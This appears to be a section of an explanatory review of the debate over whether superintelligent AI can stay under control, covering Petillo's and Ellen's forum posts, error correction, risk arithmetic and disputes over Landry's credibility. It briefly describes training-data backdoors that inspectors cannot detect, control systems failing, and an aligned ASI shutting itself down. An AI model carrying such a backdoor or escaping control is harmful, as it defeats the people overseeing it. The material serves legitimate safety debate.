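Petillo describes the shortfall in control as a difference in kind. He argues that control breaks down for some tasks, including those that would need an ASI. He left the proof out of his post and offered an intuition about simulation instead. The atoms in a box of gas move chaotically, but their movements average out, so a physicist can predict the pressure without following any one of them. But a simulation of three bodies orbiting each other soon departs from the real orbits, because a tiny error in the starting positions grows exponentially. He asks which of these the world resembles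 more.

The orbits do show that intelligence can't extend predictions very far in a chaotic system. If an error doubles every month, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten months.

But an ASI trying to keep people alive can keep measuring and correct errors while they are still small, so it doesn't have to forecast everything from the start. For example, the James Webb Space Telescope circles an unstable point in the combined gravity of the Sun and the Earth, and would drift away without the small engine burns its operators make every few weeks. So chaos alone does not establish step 5, which also requires dangerous changes that escape correction.

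Petillo's comparison with cancer comes closer to what the step requires. The immune system suppresses most cells that become cancerous, but some resist and kill the body. If an ASI removed rogue components faster than they spread, it would always have a few, but they would never take over. Step 5 has to rule this out for every possible ASI. Petillo sets aside whether an ASI would do better or worse than an immune system, calling it a question about likelihood. This is fair in a post about plausibility, but anyone who claims a proof has to answer that question.

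In the comments, Ellen outlined how to settle the matter. Researchers would work out how much the components must change and how those changes alter what the components do. They would then compare the effects that selection acts on with those that a control system can detect, model and correct. When a reader asked for a link to the proof of step 5, Ellen pointed to a summary of the argument.

### Reliable engineering

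One commenter agreed that some error is nearly inevitable, but saw no reason why small errors must build up until the whole system goes out of control. People already run many systems with very low failure rates. The commenter suggested that an ASI could attempt less than it was capable of and use the spare resources for backups. Building such protections takes intelligence, so the commenter expected control to be easier for an ASI than for us.

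Petillo replied that an ASI would be managing world events, a much larger job than running one machine. He also argued that people depend on the living world, so they have a reason to notice when their technology damages it and to change course, whereas an ASI would not depend on it. The second point is weak if the ASI is aligned to begin with, since it would then have its own reason to care about the damage.

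Ellen repeated that backups suit software that stays the same, and added that a more intelligent system has more components, which can interact in exponentially more ways. The number of possible interactions does grow exponentially, but engineers routinely design systems so that most parts can't affect one another.

Landry used Boeing as an example. The company and the US aviation regulator both had procedures that should have kept a door from coming off an aircraft in flight, and two fatal crashes of the 737 Max had already put them on guard, but a door came off anyway. Landry imagined one worker who forgot the bolts because of a text message and another who missed the inspection after a bad morning. He agreed that control works for most problems most of the time, and that more intelligence usually helps. But he argued that a model has to be simpler than the world, so its designers must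 decide what to leave out, and they may leave out something that matters.

The example shows that careful organisations still fail. It is less useful as a guide to extinction, because nobody died and inspectors could then check the other aircraft. The comparison would hold only if a failure were impossible to recover from.

Landry made a better argument at the end of the same comment. In ordinary engineering, a system becomes easier to control as engineers discover more of the factors that matter. He claimed that with an ASI, nobody could ever assume the number of relevant unknown factors would go down, because the ASI is also learning.

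### Whether the risk can keep falling

This claim matters because a small yearly risk doesn't always add up to near-certainty, even over long periods. The result depends on how that risk changes over time. Another commenter had suspected that the argument relied on infinite time, in which everything possible eventually happens. Petillo replied that his sources assumed neither infinite time nor timescales too long to matter.

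This example is this reference's own, and its numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the chance of a fatal loss of control is 0.1% in every year that an ASI exists. Over 500 years, roughly Landry's upper estimate for extinction, the total chance is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. After 5,000 years it is above 99%, and it continues to approach 100%.

Now suppose the yearly chance starts at 0.1% but halves every 50 years, because the ASI gets better at protecting people. The first 50 years contribute about 5%, the next 50 about 2.5%, then 1.25%, and so on. The total never exceeds about 10%, however long this continues.

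A 10% chance of killing everyone would still be an excellent reason not to build the system, but it is very different from certainty. Landry's conclusion follows only if the risk cannot fall fast enough to stop the yearly chances from adding up without limit. His remark about unknown factors is the kind of premise that would establish this, but he didn't derive it in the comment, and an ASI might learn to protect people faster than its growth created new dangers.

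### Error correction

In the EA Forum thread under *The Control Problem*, a commenter proposed a more specific way to reduce the risk. They suggested that an aligned AI could design a very robust successor, with enough error-correcting code that its copies would almost never become corrupted before the end of the universe.

This is realistic for stored data. If a system keeps three copies of a bit, each with an independent 0.1% chance of flipping, and takes a majority vote, the chance of a wrong answer falls to about three in a million. More copies reduce it much further. An ASI could probably preserve a written statement of its values for as long as it liked.

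Remmelt Ellen replied that the commenter was treating error correction as magic. As in the December 2023 thread, he distinguished flipped bits from errors in how a whole system behaves. He gave the example of a backdoor, where an attacker plants examples in the training data so that the model behaves normally until a chosen input triggers different behavior. Some backdoors are built so that even an inspector with full access to the model cannot feasibly find an input that exposes the tampering.

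Ellen also argued that checking a new piece of code takes far longer than running one step of it, so the code's effects may have spread by the time the check is complete. The AI can't stop everything during the check, because the component doing the check is part of the AI. It could run new code in a sealed test system first, but Ellen replied that such a test never reproduces all the conditions the code will meet later.

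An ASI with intact values could still harm people if it fails to notice what its factories do to them. But the commenter's proposal makes it less likely that random damage will slowly change what the ASI wants and lead to disaster. The argument then has to rely on what the system learns and on the side effects of its actions.

### Whether an aligned ASI would shut itself down

A commenter on Petillo's post compared an aligned ASI to a villager who loves his neighbours and is bitten by a werewolf. If he learned that at the next full moon he would turn into a monster and kill them all, and that nobody would be able to stop him, he would kill himself first. The commenter argued that if people can work out that an ASI will not stay aligned, an aligned ASI can too, and would shut itself down. Someone else added that a more capable villager would also make sure that no werewolf ever bit anyone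 again.

Landry accused the commenter of assuming what needed proof, because under the theory an ASI cannot keep reliably protecting people. This was unfair, because Petillo's post starts with an aligned ASI and describes how it loses that alignment. Landry also argued that an ASI that found alignment impossible might give up on people and pursue its other goals. That is possible, but such an ASI would never have been aligned in the sense the commenter meant.

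Ellen tried to mediate by separating two meanings of alignment. He thinks developers might be able to build a system that pursues specified goals in particular contexts, but that comprehensive care for whatever people need, wherever they are, is physically impossible. In his view, the villager's love for his neighbours is the second kind, so the story starts from something nobody can build. He also warned that selection might disable the shutdown mechanism before the ASI realised it needed one.

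In the most useful reply, Petillo said the answer depends on when the ASI works it out. If it is still inside a laboratory, it may only have to persuade its operators that building ASI is a bad idea. If it already runs much of the world, shutting down may make things worse, because the components hardest to switch off would remain. An ASI might also have to spread widely to stop others from building one, which would put it in the second, more dangerous position.

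The objection therefore works against the claim that every ASI, whatever its values, leads to extinction, because an ASI that foresaw the problem early enough could refuse to go any further. This would be little comfort to the developer, who would have spent a fortune on a system that advised against its own use.

### Petillo's later posts

Petillo then wrote a sequence of posts called *Substrate Needs Convergence*. Its introduction presents the strong form of the theory, which holds that building a self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with biological life is impossible in principle. In his comments, Petillo still described his own aim as showing that the theory is plausible, and said that someone else was working on a proof.

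In *Lenses of Control*, Petillo named step 5 as the biggest point of disagreement and argued that sceptics had the wrong kind of error in mind. Aircraft engineers are good at preventing crashes. They have done much less to control how jet aircraft affect society, and some of those effects, such as military demand, in turn shaped later designs. The plough increased food production and, through a long chain of consequences, helped produce dense populations, social classes and large wars. Petillo thinks the theory is about these wider effects rather than failures like crashes. He adds that an ASI trying to predict them would need a model of the entire world, including itself.

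This makes the argument easier to understand, and it answers the commenter who pointed to low failure rates in engineering. But the examples are weak evidence about what is possible, because hardly anyone tried to prevent these effects, whereas an aligned ASI would at least try. Petillo himself says that companies often profit by leaving others to deal with such effects.

*Lenses of Control* also repeats Ellen's claim that evolution must overpower control because it acts on every part of a system. But a force can act on every part of a system and still be weak, and the post does not compare the strength of evolution with that of control.

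A third post, *The Robot, the Puppet-master, and the Psychohistorian*, offers three pictures of AGI. A clever robot might fly off into space and leave Earth alone. A puppet-master running factories and swarms of robots would want Earth's resources and have little to fear from its own machines. The psychohistorian, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels who predicts and steers history, can only nudge a world too chaotic to follow his plan. Petillo argues that a self-sufficient AGI must be like the psychohistorian, but without Asimov's assumption that chaos averages out. One reader answered that chaos is bounded and comes in degrees, so an ASI would be closer to the puppet-master. Petillo called this a valid crux.

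In a long exchange under the March 2024 post, a commenter called Dakara proposed a hundred or more layers of defence, each of which would replace any other that malfunctioned. Dakara also suggested that an ASI could limit its own complexity. Petillo worried that someone else would then build an AI without such limits. He summed up the disagreement in a formula:

y = xᵃ − xᵇ

Petillo uses *y* for the AI's effect on the world and *x* for its capability. The exponent *a* sets how fast the power of control grows with capability, and *b* sets how fast the number of things needing control grows. If *b* is larger than *a*, the effect is positive only when *x* is below 1. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, for example, a capability of 0.5 gives +0.25 and a capability of 10 gives −90. Petillo's second premise is that an AI with *x* below 1 is too weak to prevent disaster from other sources, including other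 AIs.

The formula shows what someone would have to measure, but it assumes the point where control fails. If control starts with a thousandfold advantage, so that *y* = 1000*x* − *x*², the effect stays positive until capability reaches 1,000. Even if danger grows faster than control, an AI might do much good before reaching that point, and could stop there. Petillo said he did not know how to prove either premise, and that the control theory he had seen on the subject was too complex for him to follow. He and Dakara eventually agreed that people could rigorously investigate the strengths of the competing forces.

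### Perpetual control

In *Designing for perpetual control* (October 2025), Ellen imagines a machine that keeps modifying itself in response to the world for as long as it runs. If only a tiny fraction of the possible paths of modification are safe, he asks, won't it eventually take an unsafe one? He compares it to a perpetual motion machine, which would fail because it loses energy to its surroundings. The learning machine would keep running but gradually lose its ability to run as its makers intended.

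The post gives a clearer basis for the comparison with perpetual motion that Ellen had used since List 3. He says the machine is an idealisation and the practical concern is what happens over hundreds of years. But counting paths does not show which one the machine will take. Almost every possible sequence of steering movements would send a car off the road, yet drivers mostly stay on it. As in the falling-risk example, a machine can run forever without becoming certain to fail if it gets safer quickly enough. A conservation law forbids perpetual motion, but Ellen does not identify an equivalent law for control. In a footnote, he credits a colleague, Robert Kralisch, with asking whether a few stable parts could keep the rest on a safe path. A proof would have to settle that question, which is still open.

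A commenter objected that humanity also keeps learning and changing, so the same reasoning would apply to us. *Lenses of Control* had already answered that people need the living world, which restrains them from destroying it. Ellen's post similarly requires that the thing at risk depend on conditions the machine can do without. The closest human parallel is therefore our treatment of species we don't need. People have driven many of them to extinction, mostly without meaning to, and this is better evidence for Ellen's worry than perpetual motion is.

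## The dispute over the writing style and the work's credibility

Some researchers judged from the writing that the work was not serious, and never argued with its premises. Critics repeatedly quoted Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who once led OpenAI's work on the subject. He wrote of one of Landry's essays that "the entire scientific community would probably consider this writing to be crankery". Ellen said that he tried to clarify several parts of the argument in reply, and that Christiano answered little or not at all. Ellen later complained that Christiano had picked out a statement of the conclusion, misread it, and dismissed the whole project.

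Christiano was predicting how scientists would react to the writing, which is different from finding a mistake in it. It's also hard to accuse him of wanting the argument to fail. One commenter pointed out that Christiano often said how useful it would be to have hard evidence that an alignment approach was doomed, and added that a correct impossibility proof would probably delight him. Ellen said he respected that attitude.

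One reader did give reasons for rejecting another of Landry's texts. By this reader's account, Landry argued that anyone who reasons logically must accept some axioms with complete certainty. Many LessWrong users think nobody should be completely certain of anything, so Landry saw no point in showing them a proof until they changed their minds. The reader called this thoroughly mistaken and cited work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on how to hold consistent degrees of belief about mathematical statements. The reader seems right, since a mathematician can check every line of a proof and still allow a small chance of having missed an error.

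### Why the proof did not come first

Another commenter, Rekrul, told Ellen that he was only setting off more "crank alarms". Ellen replied with his reasons for not simply sharing the proof.

Ellen thought that AI safety researchers tend to skip to the conclusion and ask whether they believe it. He also thought they expect a proof about idealised objects that can be counted, as in pure mathematics, whereas Landry's has to start from physical theory. Landry's background is in analytic philosophy and he does not use mathematical notation, so Ellen expected that even an accomplished mathematician who skimmed the text would misjudge it. One grant investigator had assumed that the formal reasoning would be in mathematical notation. Another had warned that researchers would dislike the conclusion so much that few would try to read a formal version.

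Ellen also feared that a full version of the argument would lose most readers before the key steps and that a short one would confuse them. He said that Landry had already formalised most parts of the argument, but that they would publish a condensed summary first. In the meantime, he wanted critics to discuss individual distinctions with them, and wrote that it was up to critics to show that their own reasoning contained no jumps.

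These are good reasons to write an introduction, but not to delay publishing the formal version, which readers who prefer the introduction can ignore. Biased readers are also a reason to publish now rather than wait for sympathetic ones, because if a proof is clear enough, a hostile reader has to find the faulty step or accept the result.

Another commenter asked Ellen for a short, fully specified argument with a simple setup. Ellen replied that a simple toy model would leave things out, while a complete argument would overwhelm people. He added that most mathematicians would have struggled to read Gödel's original paper on incompleteness, because Gödel had to create a new language for it. The commenter came to agree that the request was not very sensible, but still thought that an incomplete toy model would be a big help.

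Gödel's example weakens Ellen's case. The 1931 paper is about 25 pages long and concerns a kind of formal system that logicians already knew. John von Neumann heard Gödel describe the first result at a conference in 1930 and derived the second himself within weeks. The paper was difficult, but specialists could check it without Gödel's help. By contrast, Ellen says he needed a year of questioning Landry before he was satisfied with Landry's work.

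### The January 2024 funding thread

The dispute resumed when AI Safety Camp ran out of money. In the comments on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a researcher whom another commenter addressed as Thomas suggested that funders might have had good reasons to say no. One of his concerns was that Ellen kept posting work by Landry that he was 90% sure was crankery. He cited Christiano's remark and a post that had fallen to −46 karma. He worried that someone who helped run a research programme might be unable to tell good research from bad, and later added that he did not mean to attack Ellen's character.

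In his first reply, Ellen called Christiano's comment "somewhat hyperbolic" and asked Thomas to judge the response to it on its merits. He added, for anyone who really wanted social proof, that Landry had received $170,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker. He also said that Anders Sandberg, an existential risk researcher, had discussed the argument in depth for six hours.

Thomas answered that he couldn't tell whether the response was reasonable because he didn't understand it. He said he might need to read Landry to find out, but he found Landry hard to read and thought he was more than 90% likely to be a crank. Ellen called this honest, suggested waiting for people with time to study the argument, and asked what Thomas made of the remaining chance. He argued that even if the reasoning was 95% likely to be unsound, learning that alignment could not work would change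 what the whole field should do.

Ellen's point about value is a good one, and it supports paying a few qualified people to examine the argument and publish what they find. This would cost very little compared with what funders spend on alignment. But the point doesn't show that Thomas in particular should have read Landry, and it holds only if the examination would reach a verdict. If a reader spends weeks on the notes and still can't tell whether a step is valid, the field has learned almost nothing, so clear writing makes checking more useful as well as easier.

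Linda, Ellen's co-organiser, wrote that she was still trying to understand why he thought alignment was impossible. She said this mattered little for the camp, since each of them chose projects independently and most were hers. A donor who had just given €5,000 recalled Ellen posting "cranky technical stuff" during an earlier camp, but had still found the camp fantastic. These replies are a decent defence of the camp, which went on to a tenth edition. They neither support nor undermine Landry's argument, though Linda's remark shows how hard it was to follow even for someone who worked closely with Ellen and wished him well.

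### "Proof" and the 517-page book

By October 2024 Ellen was also an organiser of Stop AI, a protest group that planned a peaceful sit-in to block the entrance to OpenAI's office. He defended the plan in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, which scored −19 on the EA Forum. One supporter asked him not to tie the group to the claim that extinction was more than 99% likely, because even natural allies would have to say they disagreed with it.

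A more hostile commenter listed what they saw as classic signs of a crank, including claiming a full mathematical proof that safe AI is impossible, invoking Gödel's theorem and Galois theory (the branch of algebra that explains why some equations have no general solution formula), and formatting the result "as a poem". Ellen denied ever claiming a mathematical proof. He said that Landry had reasoned in a formal analytic notation, and that the comparisons with Gödel and Galois were only teaching aids for people who knew those results. He also said that Landry's short lines made each claim easier to parse.

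The commenter accepted the correction about Gödel and Galois but still considered the unusual use of "proof" a strong warning sign. They argued that anyone who wants to demonstrate a scientific fact is responsible for communicating it in a clear and standard way. Landry had made this harder by building on his own philosophy, so readers would have to finish his 517-page book *An Immanent Metaphysics* before he would be satisfied that they understood him. The commenter asked whether Christiano was supposed to remain "radically uncertain" about Landry until he had read it.

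Ellen conceded the point about the word and said that he and Landry now wrote "formal reasoning" instead. He noted that engineers who verify software and hardware also write proofs outside ordinary mathematical notation. They do, but their notations have fixed rules, often strict enough for a computer to check each step. A sceptic needs some equivalent of those rules from Landry, whatever symbols he uses.

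Ellen said that the terms in Landry's book were meant to stay close to everyday usage, though the philosophy underneath was "notoriously complicated". He then cited Jim Rutt, a former chair of the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems. Rutt distrusts metaphysics, but he read the book, decided that it was not nonsense, and invited Landry onto his podcast for a three-part interview. Ellen admitted that a listener would not immediately understand the ideas.

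Rutt's approval is some evidence that Landry is a serious thinker, but it concerns his metaphysics, and he could have written a sound book on metaphysics and still be wrong about AI. Readers can assess much of the AI argument without the book, because neither *The Control Problem* nor Petillo's nine steps requires them to accept Landry's metaphysics first, and both contain claims specific enough to dispute.

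Ellen was inconsistent about authority. He rightly wrote that an insider's status is not a reliable way to check an argument, but in the same thread he asked why Sandberg would be working with Landry if Landry was a crank. Both sides used reputation as a shortcut, which is normal when people are short of time. Ellen had also said that busy people could rely on rough judgments for now, as long as they left room for someone else to examine the argument properly. That is a fair standard, and Christiano's "probably" comes fairly close to meeting it.

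Ellen also thought people should check whether each premise fits the world, then whether each step follows, and accept the conclusion, however extreme, if they find no fault. He said this kind of reasoning is necessarily black and white. An argument is either valid or not, but premises about the physical world are uncertain, and the doubts add up. If an argument needs ten independent premises and a reader gives each a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. A reader could therefore find no error and still reasonably reject Stop AI's figure of more than 99%.

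The thread eventually reached the argument itself. The hostile commenter raised the same objection about reliable engineering as Petillo's readers, using chip factories as the example. Ellen replied that factories depend on human workers and suppliers, so a factory that harmed too many of them could not keep running, whereas a self-sufficient AGI would have no such constraint. This is one of his better answers because it identifies a safeguard that people rarely notice, but it does not show that an AGI's own controls would fail. Landry wrote further responses on his own site, and Ellen remarked that the critics had gone quiet once the discussion moved past the superficial points.

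### Critics who had worked through it

Ellen often said that people called the work crankery without examining it, though some of them had examined it. In a later discussion of the camp's funding, Lucius, a former participant, said that he had gone over the argument with Ellen, who had engaged energetically and in good faith. They had also commented on a shared document with Landry. Lucius found Landry's arguments unconvincing but could not get Ellen to see why. Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, had also failed to persuade Ellen, and Lucius gave up because continuing felt draining and pointless. He still liked and respected Ellen, but thought Ellen was wrong in the way people imagine when they hear the word "crank".

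Ellen objected that saying one is unconvinced is not an argument. He recalled that Lucius had expected a superintelligence to be powerful enough to control any downstream effect that evolution could select for, and said he had kept investigating that view after Lucius left. He thought Pope's objections relied on picturing AGI as a set of internal agents that one could track. Another commenter was harsher, saying people had already spent many hours giving Ellen specific feedback and that a community must at some point be able to reach a judgment.

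Two people rejected the work after studying it, which doesn't refute it but makes it harder to blame its poor reception on skimming. Their experience also suggests that more conversation wouldn't have settled the matter, because each side came away thinking the other had missed the point. A written formal argument would at least let a third person see which step they disagreed about.

### The Hashiness Model

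Landry's published material consists largely of notes on his website, many written in answer to a particular person. He wrote one after a physicist insisted that very good error-correcting code would solve the problem. Ellen expected a transcript of Landry's conversation with Sandberg to be posted on the forum, and privately sent an edited copy to the commenter who had asked for a formal argument. Readers can learn about an idea from notes and transcripts, but they still have to assemble the proof themselves.

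The Hashiness Model is the most direct attempt at a mathematical version of the argument. Remmelt Ellen's EA Forum page lists a project proposal, *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, dated 9 November 2024, with 2 points and no comments. Ellen later said that Sandberg and two mathematicians were working on it at AI Safety Camp.

The name comes from cryptographic hash functions, which turn any input into a string of fixed length. Changing one letter of the input scrambles the whole string, and nobody knows a practical way to predict the result without running the function. The model concerns how closely an AGI's behaviour resembles this. If the resemblance is weak, similar outputs have similar effects, so a controller that knows one safe course of action can infer that similar ones are probably safe too. If it is strong, lethal and harmless sequences of outputs are mixed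 together, and the controller can infer almost nothing about one sequence from another.

Ellen wanted the model to show that no control system could keep an AGI's outputs out of the lethal region for long, even under cautious assumptions about this resemblance and about how easy it is to keep the environment fit for humans. He meant it to demonstrate the "fundamental inequality" between evolution and control that he had presented to Mitchell.

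This improves on the earlier comparisons with perpetual motion because it gives critics a quantity to dispute. The result would depend on where a real AGI falls on the scale, and real systems exist at both extremes. A heater reliably warms a room, but nobody can forecast the weather on a given day next year. A convincing theorem would also have to show that an AGI could not run its own factories while taking only actions whose effects it understands.

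The hostile commenter from the October thread had read the research proposal and expected a paper by Landry and Sandberg to offer something like Rice's theorem, not crankery. They thought the result would be correct but only slightly relevant to AI because its premises would be too strong. Ellen replied that such theorems at least establish that control has some limits.

Sandberg's involvement is the best sign that a qualified outsider found something worth developing. But Ellen credited him with examining the part about insufficient control, which does not by itself imply that everyone dies. When Ellen described the work at the camp, he still described putting a core part of the argument into maths as future work, and he told one critic that he would be interested to see the response once that was done.
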